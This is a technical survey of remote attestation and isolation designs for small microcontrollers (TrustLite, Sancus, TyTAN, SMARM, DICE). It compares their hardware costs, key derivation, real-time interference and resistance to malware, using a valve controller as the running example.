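The modules need no shared secret beforehand. A jump to an entry point always reaches the module at that address, and the message travels in processor registers, which the exception engine hides if an interrupt arrives. B needs the token because the hardware does not identify the caller. Malware could call B and claim to be A, but B sends its reply to the real A, so the malware never learns N_B and cannot compute tk.

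A single check is enough because no module can lose or exchange its memory until the next reset. The rules cannot change before then, and without virtual memory, nothing can map B's addresses to different contents after A's check.

Modules can also share a block of memory for larger messages, but this uses up regions quickly. Sharing between two modules takes one code region and one data region if their code is adjacent, and four or more regions if it is not.

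### What TrustLite costs and where it stops

Koeberl and colleagues built TrustLite into Siskiyou Peak, a 32-bit research processor from Intel, and ran it on an FPGA. They measured TrustLite's size in one-bit registers and lookup tables, which are small blocks that implement logic. They also list figures for Sancus, which its designers added to a 16-bit MSP430. The totals for four modules below are calculated from these figures.

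| | TrustLite registers | TrustLite lookup tables | Sancus registers | Sancus lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified processor | 5,528 | 14,361 | 998 | 2,322 |
| Fixed addition | 278 | 417 | 586 | 1,138 |
| Each module | 116 | 182 | 213 | 307 |
| Safe interrupts, each module | 34 | 22 | – | – |
| Total added for four modules | 878 | 1,233 | 1,438 | 2,366 |

Four modules with safe interrupts add about 16% to the registers of TrustLite's processor, Siskiyou Peak, and 9% to its lookup tables. In Sancus, four modules more than double the size of the MSP430 core. Much of the difference in percentages arises because Siskiyou Peak is about six times as large as the MSP430.

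The absolute numbers are fairer to compare, but they still favour TrustLite because Sancus's figures include a hash circuit and storage for a 128-bit key per module, while TrustLite's include neither. However, TrustLite handles 32-bit addresses, and Koeberl and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit version would need about half the hardware.

They also say that TrustLite can support 20 modules with the hardware Sancus needs for 9, but this leaves out safe interrupts. With safe interrupts included, the figures in the table give about 16 modules.

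Supporting a single module adds 394 registers and 599 lookup tables. Koeberl and colleagues suggest using this configuration to imitate SMART by combining the Secure Loader with SMART's attestation code. They note that SMART needs an extra 4 KB of ROM. In TrustLite, the attestation code would still take up program memory, but the manufacturer could update it.

The manufacturer fixes the number of regions when it makes the chip. Ordinary memory protection units of the time had 12 or 16, and the valve controller's table needs 10 to 12, depending on whether the entry points count separately. Koeberl and colleagues had no trouble meeting their processor's timing with up to 32 regions. A module also keeps its regions until the next reset, so the plant has to restart the controller to replace the checker, which matters little for a valve that already stops for maintenance.

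A more serious limitation is that TrustLite assumes the modules and the Secure Loader have no exploitable bugs. If a malformed command could overflow a buffer in the checker, an attacker could use the checker's permissions to move the valve. T would still be correct because the checker's code would not have changed. TrustLite helps only by keeping the protected code small enough to examine closely.

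### Sancus: keys that depend on the code

Sancus protects and measures each module in the processor itself instead of using a Secure Loader. Noorman and colleagues designed it this way so that several companies could install software on one device without trusting each other or the operating system. Untrusted software copies a module into memory and then runs a special instruction that turns on the protection and derives a key for the module.

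Noorman (2017), in *Sancus*, his doctoral thesis, describes the design in detail. Each device, or node, N has its own master key K_N, stored in the processor. The operator of the devices knows K_N and uses it to derive a key for each software provider SP:

K_{N,SP} = KDF(K_N, SP)

KDF is a key derivation function and SP is the provider's public identifier. The operator gives this key to the provider. The key for a software module SM then follows from

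K_{N,SP,SM} = KDF(K_{N,SP}, SM)

SM is the module's identity, which consists of its code and the memory addresses of its code and data. The processor computes both steps itself, and software can never read the result. A module can use its own key only through instructions that encrypt, decrypt and authenticate data.

Suppose the safety office is the provider of the checker. It learns from the controller where the checker was loaded, reconstructs the same memory image, and derives the key on its own server. It then sends a nonce n, and the checker answers with the pressure v and

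T = MAC(K_{N,SP,SM}, n ‖ v)

If malware had changed one byte of the checker before protection began, the processor would have derived a different key, and T would be wrong. Once protection begins, the hardware prevents all software, including the checker itself, from writing to the checker's code, so the controller does not have to measure the code again for every request. The tag also shows that the approved checker supplied v, whereas SMART needs two measurements to show this.

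However, the checker must not have an entry point that computes a MAC over arbitrary input, because malware could call it with a false pressure and get a valid T. Noorman relies on module developers to avoid this.

The plant operator can derive every key on the device from K_N, and could therefore forge evidence that the checker is running. If the safety office is meant to check the operator, someone other than the operator has to hold K_N. Noorman discusses public-key cryptography as an improvement to the design. Giving each controller an independent master key at least ensures that extracting one controller's key does not expose the others.

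*Sancus 2.0* (Noorman, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2017) added a more efficient cryptographic circuit and confidential loading, in which the provider sends a module encrypted and the processor decrypts it while turning on the module's protection. In the original version, any software on the device could read a module's code.

### One data section per module

Sancus gives every module exactly one code section, with one entry point at its start, and one data section. Van Bulck, Noorman and colleagues explain in *Secure Resource Sharing for Embedded Protected Module Architectures* (2015) that a module takes control of a peripheral if its data section covers the peripheral's addresses. The address of the data section is part of the module's identity, so a correct T also shows that the valve's addresses belong to the module that computed it.

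But a data section is one continuous block, and the valve's addresses are unlikely to be next to free memory where the checker could keep its stack and variables. Noorman solves this by splitting a driver into two modules. On the valve controller, a tiny gate module would have the valve's addresses as its data section and would only read and write them, keeping its temporary values in processor registers. The checker would hold the logic and the private data.

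The gate accepts calls only from the checker. Sancus gives every module a number when its protection starts, and one instruction returns the number of a module's caller. The gate has no memory to store the checker's number, so the programmer writes the expected number into the gate's code. If the checker has received a different number when it starts, it stops. It also verifies the gate's code and confirms that the gate's data section covers the valve. Once the safety office has verified the checker, the office knows that the checker either controls the valve or has stopped.

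Noorman measured how much this approach slows the drivers for two devices. A protected driver for a push button took about 13 times as long to run as an unprotected one, but a protected driver for a slow text display was only about 7% slower. The slowdown for a valve would be closer to the display's, because a valve takes far longer to move than a button takes to read.

Exclusive control also prevents other programs from using the device unless its owner gives them access. Van Bulck and colleagues built a module that owns a flash drive and lets other modules read and write particular files, based on a list of permitted callers. These file permissions do not survive a restart, because Sancus assigns modules new numbers at every boot. The valve's checker has a similar role, but it applies a rule about pressure instead of a list of callers.

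Communication between Sancus modules has much less overhead after the first request. In Noorman's test, one module requested a reading from a sensor module, processed it and encrypted the result together with a nonce. Sancus added 26,834 cycles to the first request, about 3.4 milliseconds at 8 MHz, mainly because the requesting module had to verify the sensor module's 230 bytes of code. It then stored the sensor module's number and checked only that on later requests, which reduced the overhead to 3,481 cycles, or about 0.4 milliseconds.

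### Comparison with SMART

| | SMART | TrustLite | Sancus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted on the device | Access-control hardware and the attestation code in ROM | EA-MPU, exception engine, Secure Loader and attestation module | Processor hardware |
| Updating protected code | Impossible for the attestation code | Possible, with a reset | Possible without a reset |
| Interrupts during protected code | Off during measurement | Allowed | Not safely supported in the 2013 version |
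| Response to a forbidden access | Reset | Fault handler | Reset in the 2013 version |
| Hardware added | About 10% of the chip, mostly ROM | 394 registers and 599 lookup tables for one module | 799 registers and 1,445 lookup tables for one module |

In all three designs, the application module must also be correct, so the row on trust covers only the hardware and software beneath it. Sancus has the least that must be trusted. In a parking application that Noorman built from several modules, the safety of the result depended on 690 of about 40,000 lines of code and configuration, or 1.7%. Almost all the rest was the operating system, the network software and the module loader. TrustLite doesn't require trust in the operating system either, but a mistake in its Secure Loader undermines every module.

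Sancus handles updates best. Each new version of the checker automatically gets a different key, which the safety office can compute without exchanging a new secret with the controller. TrustLite needs a restart, which is a small inconvenience, but its rules are more flexible. A TrustLite module can have several data regions, so the checker's regions could cover both its variables and the valve without a separate gate.

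Doubling the processor core for Sancus would add only about 9% to the area of a complete MSP430 chip, close to SMART's 10%, and tripling it would add about 17%. These percentages combine Noorman's figure of about 11,000 gate equivalents for the unmodified core with the 128,000 that El Defrawy and colleagues estimated for a complete chip with its memory. The slower clock is unlikely to matter, because Noorman's Sancus versions, though slower than the 51 MHz his unmodified core reached on an FPGA, still ran well above the valve controller's 8 MHz.

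TrustLite handles interrupts better than Sancus. Koeberl and colleagues criticise both earlier designs for resetting the chip and clearing its memory when something goes wrong. A valve controller that does this loses control of the valve in the middle of an operation. Noorman later showed that a Sancus module can serve as an interrupt handler. The processor records which interrupt called the module, so malware cannot fake one. This lets a module respond to a sensor, but does not by itself let the operating system safely interrupt a long calculation inside a module.

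Private memory and sole control of the valve do not guarantee that the checker gets any processor time. In the access table above, the operating system controls the timer and decides when to call the checker, so malware there can prevent it from running by never calling it. The valve then stays where it is, which is safe if the danger comes from opening it, but not if it has to open to relieve pressure. TrustLite allows a module to handle interrupts and control peripherals itself, so the Secure Loader could give the timer to the checker. The checker would then run at regular intervals even with a hostile operating system, as long as other software could not turn interrupts off.

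## TyTAN and attestation under real-time deadlines

SMART's attestation code disables interrupts for the 287 milliseconds it takes to measure 1 KB. A valve that moves a few times an hour can probably tolerate that pause, but a motor may not. Electric drives usually have an inner control loop that reads the current in the motor's windings and corrects the voltage. If that loop runs every 100 microseconds, the pause skips about 2,870 corrections in a row. The drive would keep applying its last voltage while the motor turned, so the current could rise until a protective circuit cut the power.

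Slower loops are also disrupted, though less. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on motor controllers that adjust their output every 20 milliseconds, and such a controller would miss 14 adjustments. *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a fire alarm that reads its temperature sensor every second. Measuring 1 GB of memory takes about 7 seconds on the paper's single-board computer, so a fire that starts just after the measurement begins could burn for 7 seconds before the alarm sounds.

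*TyTAN* (Brasser, El Mahjoub and colleagues, 2015), a design from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Intel Labs, lets the processor interrupt a measurement. It combines TrustLite's EA-MPU with FreeRTOS and runs on the same Intel research processor at 48 MHz.

### How TyTAN loads a task

Programs on TyTAN are called tasks. The hardware keeps tasks out of each other's memory. The operating system can read and change the memory of a normal task but not of a secure task. The plant could run the checker as a secure task and the network software as a normal one.

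TrustLite's access rules stay fixed until the next reset. TyTAN's trusted driver can add and remove EA-MPU rules at any time, so the plant could load a new checker without restarting the controller. The driver is one of six trusted components that start through secure boot. The others save registers during interrupts, pass messages between tasks, measure tasks, answer remote attestation requests, and store data. TyTAN therefore has more trusted software than TrustLite. A bug in its driver could also be exploited at any time, whereas TrustLite's Secure Loader stops running once the operating system starts.

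Loading a secure task takes six steps:

1. The operating system allocates memory for the task.
2. It copies the program there and adjusts the addresses inside it.
3. It prepares the task's stack.
4. The driver sets an EA-MPU rule that keeps all other software, including the operating system, out of this memory. Only the trusted components can still reach it.
5. The measuring task computes a hash of the program, its static data and its initial stack.
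6. The operating system adds the new task to its schedule.

The untrusted operating system does the first three steps, but any change it makes to the program will alter the hash. Nothing can change the program during hashing, because its memory is closed before hashing begins and the new task cannot run until hashing finishes. The processor can therefore pause the measuring task whenever another task is due.

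Step 2 is complicated because these chips have no virtual memory, so a program has to contain the real addresses of its own functions and data. Suppose the manufacturer built the checker as if it started at address 0, with a jump to address 0x120. If the operating system loads the checker at 0x8000, it has to change the jump to 0x8120. This adjustment, called relocation, would give the same checker a different hash at every location. The measuring task therefore temporarily reverses the adjustments before it computes the hash. The safety office needs only one reference value, whereas with Sancus it has to know where the module was loaded.

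Reversing the adjustments may also create a weakness. Brasser and colleagues do not include the list of adjusted addresses in the hash. If the operating system supplies that list, malware there could add 0x8000 to an ordinary instruction and put its address on the list. The measuring task would then subtract 0x8000, and the hash would match the approved checker even though the processor runs something else. Hashing the list as well would prevent this.

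### Identities and keys

The hash becomes the task's identity, id_t. TyTAN has one secret platform key K_p, which only trusted components can read, and it derives a separate key for each task:

K_t = HMAC(id_t | K_p)

The storage component uses K_t to encrypt whatever the task saves. A modified checker has a different identity and therefore a different key, so it cannot read the original checker's data. A legitimate update cannot read it either, so the plant would have to transfer the pressure limit to the new version some other way.

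For remote attestation, TyTAN authenticates id_t with a MAC under a key K_a, which it also derives from K_p. With the safety office's nonce n included, the answer would be

T = MAC(K_a, n ‖ id_t)

Attestation is fast because TyTAN has already hashed the program during loading. At the hashing speed the TyTAN paper reports, a MAC over such a short message should take about 0.3 milliseconds, and the processor can interrupt it. The attestation response describes the program as it was when loaded, so the EA-MPU has to prevent later changes.

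Tasks also use identities to address messages to each other. The sender puts the message and the receiver's identity in processor registers and triggers an interrupt. A trusted component then identifies the sender from the hardware and writes the message and the sender's identity into the receiver's memory. This avoids the nonce exchange that TrustLite's modules need. To save time, the prototype uses only the first 64 bits of each hash. A supplier could find a harmless program and a malicious one that share those 64 bits in roughly 2³² attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, and could then submit the harmless one for approval and install the other.

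### The cruise-control test and its costs

Brasser and colleagues tested TyTAN on a simulated cruise control with three secure tasks. One read the accelerator pedal and another controlled the engine, both running 1,500 times per second. When the driver switched on cruise control, TyTAN loaded a third task to read a radar sensor. Loading took 27.8 milliseconds, about 42 periods of the other two tasks, but both kept running at 1,500 times per second throughout.

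The result shows that loading does not have to block control tasks, but the evidence covers only one scenario and how often the tasks ran, so some runs may have started late. The guarantee also depends on the operating system. Brasser and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the operating system can disrupt the device's operation, as with TrustLite.

Creating a secure task of 3,962 bytes took 642,241 cycles, or 13.4 milliseconds at 48 MHz, compared with 208,808 cycles for a normal task. Two thirds of the time for the secure task went into the measurement, which took 433,433 cycles. The paper also gives a formula for the measurement time in cycles:

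T ≈ 4,300 + 3,900b + 100 + 500a

where b is the number of memory blocks and a is the number of adjusted addresses, nine for this task. SHA-1, the hash function used in the prototype, works on blocks of 64 bytes, which makes b = 62 and gives about 251,000 cycles. This is only 58% of the measured time. To match it, the blocks would have to be about 36 bytes long, which is an unlikely size. Interruptions may explain the difference, since the paper lists them as a third factor that the formula leaves out.

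The measured task is therefore a safer basis for estimates than the formula. It averaged 109 cycles per byte, so measuring 32 KB would take about 75 milliseconds. With interrupts off for that long, a motor control loop that runs every 100 microseconds would miss about 750 corrections, even on this much faster processor.

In TyTAN, sending a message to another task takes 1,324 cycles, or 28 microseconds, which is more than a quarter of the current loop's period. Interrupting and resuming a secure task takes another 10 microseconds. The loop would probably have to run within a single task and exchange messages only occasionally.

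TyTAN also increases the operating system's memory use by 15.92%, from 215,617 to 249,943 bytes. The extra 34 KB alone would not fit in the valve controller's 32 KB of program memory. Brasser and colleagues give the MSP430 as an example of their target devices, but their prototype would need a chip with considerably more memory.

### Malware that moves or erases itself

TyTAN can safely interrupt a measurement only because it closes the task's memory first. TrustLite also allows interrupts, but does not by itself prevent the memory from changing during a measurement. Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security*, point out that the result may then describe a combination of contents that the memory never held at any single moment. They call a result R consistent with the memory M at time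 t if

R = F(M_t)

where F is the hash or MAC and M_t is the content of the memory at time t.

Malware can exploit an inconsistent measurement by moving into memory that has already been measured (migratory malware) or by erasing itself before the measurement reaches it (transient malware). If the result matches the approved software and is consistent with memory as it was at at least one moment during the measurement, no migratory malware has escaped detection. To also catch transient malware, the result has to be consistent with memory as it was when the measurement started.

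TyTAN stops a task from running while it is being measured, but other tasks continue to run. Malware spread over several tasks could therefore have one of them clean up another during measurement. Carpent and colleagues note that the malware would first have to break the isolation between tasks, for example through a bug in the operating system.

An alternative is to copy the memory and measure the copy while other tasks run. This needs spare memory for the copy, but the valve controller has at most 16 KB of working memory for a 32 KB program. The copying also has to be uninterrupted, or malware can move during it, so this approach shortens the pause but does not remove it.

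### Locking memory

A trusted component can make memory read-only during the measurement, so other tasks can run but cannot change what is being measured. The simplest version locks everything until the measurement ends. Carpent and colleagues also propose two versions that lock each block for only part of the measurement.

| | All-Lock | Dec-Lock | Inc-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Locks all memory | Locks all memory | Locks nothing |
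| After measuring a block | Keeps it locked | Unlocks it | Keeps it locked |
| Result is consistent with | The whole measurement | The start | The end |
| Migratory malware | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Transient malware | Caught | Caught | Missed |

With Dec-Lock and Inc-Lock, a block stays locked for half of the measurement on average. Measuring the memory that control tasks write to most often last with Inc-Lock, or first with Dec-Lock, can reduce the disruption further. All-Lock and Inc-Lock can also keep the memory locked after the measurement ends, so the verifier knows the device's state at an agreed later time.

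Locking adds little run-time overhead, but a task must wait to write to a locked block. This should rarely matter for program memory, because a controller seldom rewrites its own program while running. Locking working memory is harder, because a motor's control loop updates its variables in every period. Locking also needs a memory protection unit that trusted code can reconfigure during operation, which the cheapest microcontrollers lack.

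### Measuring in a secret order

*Remote attestation of IoT devices via SMARM* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2018) proposes SMARM, a scheme that locks no memory. The attestation code divides memory into n blocks and measures them in a random order generated from the attestation key and the verifier's nonce. It disables interrupts while measuring each block and lets other tasks run between blocks. The verifier has the same key, so it can reconstruct the order and check the result. Malware can count how many blocks the code has measured, but it cannot tell which ones.

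The best strategy for malware that fits in one block is to move to another block after every measurement. If it picks its hiding place at random, each measurement finds it with probability 1/n, so it survives all n measurements with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

A 37% chance of escape is too high for most purposes, but the device can repeat the whole measurement in a new order. After seven passes, the chance is below 0.1%.

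SMARM does not help against transient malware, which can erase itself at the first interrupt and escape detection unless it is in the first block measured. With 512 blocks, it escapes more than 99% of the time.

Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon tested SMARM on a Cortex-M33 microcontroller at 110 MHz. They put the measurement code in the secure part of the chip, which Arm's TrustZone-M hardware separates from the operating system. During measurement, a single control task ran 10, 100 or 1,000 times per second. With measurement blocks of up to 1 KB, the task kept close to its normal rate. With 4 KB blocks, it ran at about 27% of that rate on FreeRTOS and 32% on Zephyr, another real-time operating system.

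These percentages show how often the task ran but not how late each run started. A pass over 512 blocks of 1 KB takes 490 milliseconds, or nearly one millisecond per block. A task due every millisecond could therefore start almost a whole period late without lowering its percentage.

Smaller blocks shorten the delays but need more protected memory, because the code has to store the measurement order of more blocks. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon propose two ways to reduce this memory use. SMARM+PRNG stores one bit per block to record whether the code has measured it, and searches these bits for the next block. SMARM+FPE stores no order. It encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with a cipher whose outputs are also valid block numbers, so the code measures each block exactly once.

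| Block size and method | Protected memory (bytes) | Time per pass (ms) | Energy per pass (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes, SMARM | 13,312 | 644 | 190 |
| 64 bytes, SMARM+PRNG | 1,024 | 9,310 | 2,650 |
| 64 bytes, SMARM+FPE | 16 | 4,229 | 1,243 |
| 1 KB, SMARM | 576 | 490 | 145 |
| 1 KB, SMARM+PRNG | 64 | 526 | 153 |
| 1 KB, SMARM+FPE | 16 | 726 | 221 |

SMARM+PRNG is the best compromise at 1 KB, since it needs a ninth of the memory but takes only 7% more time. Seven passes would take about 3.7 seconds, and control tasks could run between blocks.

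Measuring memory block by block is still too slow for a motor's current loop. Even with 64-byte blocks, SMARM takes about 79 microseconds per block, which leaves little of a 100-microsecond period for the loop. On the 8 MHz valve controller, SMART's software would take about 16 milliseconds to measure 64 bytes. That may be acceptable for a slow valve, but it equals 160 periods of the current loop.

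### The clock stops too

The 4 KB result is strange for the task that runs every 100 milliseconds, because measuring 4 KB takes less than 4 milliseconds and should barely affect the task. The operating system probably lost track of time.

Real-time operating systems usually keep time by counting regular timer interrupts, called ticks. If a tick arrives while interrupts are off, the hardware remembers it and delivers it later, but it can remember only one. Joia Neto and colleagues calculate the number of lost ticks as

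max(0, ⌊(φ + A) / T⌋ − 1)

where A is the length of the pause, T the time between ticks, and φ the time since the last tick when the pause began. On a Cortex-M33 with a tick every 0.1 milliseconds, attesting 256 KB without interruption put the clock 238 milliseconds behind on FreeRTOS and 202 on Zephyr.

This fits most of the SMARM results. If the tick in that experiment was one millisecond, a 4 KB block takes about 3.8 ticks and only one is counted, so the clock runs at about 27% of normal speed. For 2 KB blocks the same calculation gives 53%, and Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon measured about 55% on FreeRTOS for the two faster tasks. The slowest task did better, at about 75%, which lost ticks alone do not explain. They treat lost ticks as a separate problem from the one they measured, but the two seem to overlap.

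Joia Neto and colleagues measured how pauses in a controller affect the motor it drives. In one test, a single 19-millisecond pause made a position controller miss its next update. The motor's position was off by up to 3.2 degrees, and the typical error over the run nearly doubled. In another test, 0.2-millisecond pauses, repeated 100 times per second, each made the controller lose one tick. After 10 seconds it was running about 100 milliseconds behind schedule, with a larger speed error.

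Their solution has the secure part of the chip count the ticks during the pause and then update the operating system's clock, timers and list of waiting tasks. This takes 120 cycles per tick on FreeRTOS and 172 on Zephyr, and needs no changes to the operating system. In both motor tests, the corrected controller performed exactly as it did without pauses. But correcting the clock does not make up for updates missed during a pause, so a controller with a 20-millisecond period would still miss 11 or 12 updates during the 238-millisecond attestation.

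### Measuring on a schedule

ERASMUS, the self-measurement scheme built on SMART+, lets a plant move the pause to a quiet time. Carpent and colleagues describe its schedule with two intervals, T_M between measurements and T_C between the server's collections. The controller stores the results in a fixed number of slots and overwrites the oldest, so it needs at least T_C/T_M slots to keep every result until collection, or 24 slots for hourly measurements and daily collection.

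Malware that arrives at a random moment and stays for a time d shorter than the measurement interval T_M is caught with probability d/T_M. With hourly measurements, malware that stays for 10 minutes is caught one time in six. Measuring more often raises this probability but takes more of the controller's time. At 8.2 seconds per measurement, hourly measurements take 0.23% of the valve controller's time, and measuring every minute would take 14%.

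The scheme also needs SMART+'s read-only clock. Without it, malware could wait for a measurement, delete the result, turn the clock back and leave. The controller would then take a clean measurement for the same time slot, and the malware could return and set the clock forward again.

Measuring at random intervals keeps malware from predicting a measurement, but it could pause a motor's control loop in the middle of a movement. On chips with the necessary hardware, combining a measurement schedule with locked memory would avoid this conflict, because a measurement could then run at any time without stopping the loop.

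A scheduled measurement is on average half an interval old when the server collects it, which may be too old for a machine that acts on the evidence within moments. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) notes that *RFC 9334* leaves the acceptable age of evidence to the verifier's policy. Before an important operation, such as a software update, the server can also request a new measurement, but the controller then has to authenticate the request and pause when asked.

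## DICE: a device identity computed at every boot

SMART, TrustLite, Sancus and TyTAN all rely on hardware that checks memory accesses for as long as the controller runs. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) needs special hardware only in the first moments after a reset. It measures software before that software starts, when there is no control loop to interrupt, and uses the measurement to derive secret keys. The controller uses those keys to answer the verifier until the next reset, so it does not have to measure memory again for each request.

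The idea comes from Microsoft. *RIoT* (England, Marochko and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a way to give even the smallest networked devices an identity and a means of attestation at almost no material cost. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also publishes the TPM standard, turned the hardware part into a specification in 2018. The current version, *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (Trusted Computing Group, 2024), is intended for designers who have no TPM available.

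### From reset to the first program

Every device holds a Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random number that manufacturers usually store in fuses, memory cells that can be written only once. The UDS must be different on every device, and no other part of the system may use it as an identity. England and colleagues recommend at least 256 bits.

The code that runs directly after DICE is called the First Measured Code, or Layer 0. The Trusted Computing Group renamed it from First Mutable Code because some manufacturers put it in ROM, and DICE measures it either way. On the valve controller, Layer 0 would be a small program that prepares the keys and then starts the main firmware, which contains the checker.

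After every reset, the chip goes through four steps:

1. DICE computes a hash of the First Measured Code. The manufacturer can also include hardware settings and configuration data that affect how this code runs.
2. DICE combines the hash with the UDS to produce the Compound Device Identifier (CDI).
3. DICE blocks access to the UDS until the next reset and erases every trace of it from memory.
4. DICE puts the CDI where only the First Measured Code can reach it, and jumps to a fixed address inside that code.

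Despite its name, the CDI is a secret and never leaves the device. The specification gives two ways to compute it:

CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

FMC is the First Measured Code and H is a hash function. Manufacturers may use either a plain hash or HMAC, because no other device has to repeat the calculation. But the specification requires the function to preserve the strength of the UDS. The Trusted Computing Group estimates that a plain hash provides bits of security equal to only about half its output length, while HMAC provides the full length. A 256-bit UDS therefore requires a 512-bit output from a plain hash but only a 256-bit output from HMAC.

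The third step has to come before the fourth because the First Measured Code may itself be malware. By the time it starts, it can no longer read the UDS. Malware can reset the chip to make the UDS readable again, but DICE then runs before the malware does.

### Keeping the UDS away from other code

DICE must have exclusive read access to the UDS, and the Trusted Computing Group leaves the mechanism to the chip designer. One option is SMART's check on the program counter. A simpler option is a latch, a circuit that software can close but only a reset can open. SMART cannot use a latch because it needs its key whenever a request arrives. DICE needs the UDS only once per boot, so a latch is enough and works without changes to the processor core.

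Some ordinary chips already have hardware suitable for DICE. *DICE* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) describes DICE-star, an implementation of DICE and Layer 0 for the STM32H753ZI, a 480 MHz Arm microcontroller. The UDS and the DICE code are stored in an area of the chip's flash memory that the processor can use only in a special mode that begins at reset. Once the processor leaves this mode, reading the area returns zeros, writing to it has no effect, and running code from it causes an error.

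A debugging port could defeat this protection, because a debugger can normally read any memory on the chip. The specification allows a port to become active only at reset or when software that runs after DICE turns it on. While the port is active, any read of the UDS, even by DICE itself, must fail or return an unrelated value such as all zeros. If a technician restarts the valve controller with a debugger attached, DICE therefore computes a CDI from zeros, and the controller's usual keys are not generated. If software turns the port on later, the UDS is already blocked, but the debugger may still be able to read keys that the running firmware holds.

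### Why changes to DICE don't show

The specification requires DICE either to be immutable by the time the device leaves the factory or to be changeable only through a secure process that the DICE manufacturer controls. The changeable kind exists mainly for complex chips, where a manufacturer may have to fix a fault in the startup code. In Texas Instruments' CC323x Wi-Fi chips, for example, DICE and Layer 0 are software that only the company's secure update process can modify.

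Changing DICE itself does not normally change the CDI, because the only inputs are the UDS and the measurement of the First Measured Code. Adding a hash of DICE to the inputs would not help much, because DICE would have to compute that hash itself and a malicious version could use the hash of the original instead. A malicious version could also read the UDS and calculate the CDI for any First Measured Code.

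The Trusted Computing Group says that customers have to trust the protections on DICE updates, and recommends that an update leave the CDI unchanged. If the chip's manufacturer installed a malicious DICE on the valve controller, the safety office would receive the same evidence as before. An immutable DICE removes this risk but makes any mistake in it permanent.

### Extending the chain upwards

The same calculation can continue after DICE. Layer 0 measures Layer 1, derives a new secret for it, erases its own secret and starts it. Writing S₀ for the CDI and Lₙ for the code of layer n, each step is

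Sₙ₊₁ = KDF(Sₙ, H(Lₙ₊₁))

England and colleagues number the layers differently. Their L0 is the ROM code that became DICE, and their L1 is what the Trusted Computing Group calls Layer 0.

Each secret depends on the one before it, so S₂ depends on the UDS and on the exact code of Layers 0, 1 and 2. Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, the documentation for phones that use the scheme, describes the CDI as acting as the next stage's UDS. Changing one program changes its own secret and those of all later programs, but not the secrets of earlier programs.

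Only DICE needs hardware to hide its secret, because the UDS is stored permanently. Each later secret exists only in working memory, and the layer can erase it. England and colleagues call this temporal protection, in contrast to the spatial protection of a security chip, which holds keys in a separate place and can use them at any time. The drawback is that a lower layer's secret is available only during boot. If the safety office wanted Layer 0 to sign a nonce with such a key, the controller would have to restart first.

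### A stable key and a changing one

Microsoft's design solves this by having Layer 0 create two key pairs. The first is the DeviceID, which identifies the device for its whole life. The second is the Alias Key, which the firmware above Layer 0 can use while it runs. In the notation of Tao and colleagues:

DeviceID = KDF(CDI)

Alias Key = KDF(CDI, FWID)

FWID is the hash of Layer 1, which on the valve controller is the main firmware with the checker. Each result is a private and public key pair. Layer 0 recomputes both pairs at every boot, and the same inputs always produce the same keys, so the controller doesn't need to store any private key in flash.

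Layer 0 then uses the private DeviceID to sign a certificate that binds the public Alias Key to the FWID. It erases the CDI and the private DeviceID, and passes the private Alias Key and the certificate to Layer 1.

When the safety office sends a nonce, Layer 1 signs it with the Alias Key and attaches the certificate. The server first checks the signature on the nonce. It then checks that a known DeviceID signed the certificate, so someone must have vouched for that DeviceID at the factory. Finally, it compares the FWID with the hash of the approved firmware. *Device Identity with DICE and RIoT* (England, Aigner and colleagues, 2017) fits these certificates into TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections, so a controller can present its evidence whenever it connects to a server.

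The device answers with one signature, regardless of firmware size. If signing takes about as long as the elliptic-curve key exchange on the MSP430, the valve controller needs a little over a second, compared with 8.2 seconds for SMART to measure 32 KB. Ordinary code can sign with interrupts on. But like any measurement taken at boot, the answer doesn't reflect later changes, and malware that takes over Layer 1 can use the same Alias Key.

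### Three boots of the valve controller

Suppose the factory starts the controller once and records its DeviceID. The table compares that boot with three later ones. In the first, nothing has changed. In the second, the plant has installed a patched checker. In the third, the checker is the original but somebody has altered Layer 0.

| | Nothing changed | Patched checker | Altered Layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
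| UDS | Same | Same | Same |
| CDI | Same | Same | New |
| DeviceID | Same | Same | New |
| FWID | Same | New | Same |
| Alias Key | Same | New | New |

After the unchanged boot, the server sees the same DeviceID, the same Alias Key and the same firmware hash.

The patch does not change Layer 0, so the server can still identify the controller by its DeviceID. The certificate contains a different FWID and public Alias Key. If the new hash is on the list of approved versions, the server can confirm that this controller started the patched checker. If malware had replaced the checker in flash, the FWID would also have changed, but the new hash would not be on the list.

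In the third case, the server receives a certificate from a DeviceID it has never seen. The certificate may contain the approved FWID, either because Layer 1 is the original or because a malicious Layer 0 wrote that value into it. The server cannot tell which is true, and treats the controller as unknown. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, calls this loss of identity "certificate deactivation".

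A legitimate repair to Layer 0 has the same effect. Tao and colleagues point out that issuing new certificates for devices already in use may mean taking them out of service or recalling them. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason never to change Layer 0. England and colleagues suggest splitting Layer 0 so that a very simple first layer provides the stable identity and the more complicated layers above it can change.

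### Why replaced code cannot get the old secret

In the third boot, an attacker who installed the altered Layer 0 wants the controller's old CDI because the old DeviceID is derived from it. DICE gives the attacker's program a different CDI, and the program cannot recover the UDS from it because the calculation is one-way. The program also cannot read the UDS directly, so it cannot compute the old CDI from the hash of the original code. Finding a malicious program with the same hash as the original is infeasible.

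The implementation must also close two gaps. A CDI from an earlier boot might survive in working memory, so England and colleagues require a reset that clears memory and any other state that could affect later execution. An attacker might also change Layer 0 between its measurement and its first instruction. Tao and colleagues have DICE copy Layer 0 into working memory, check and measure the copy, and jump to it, so changing the original in flash during this time has no effect.

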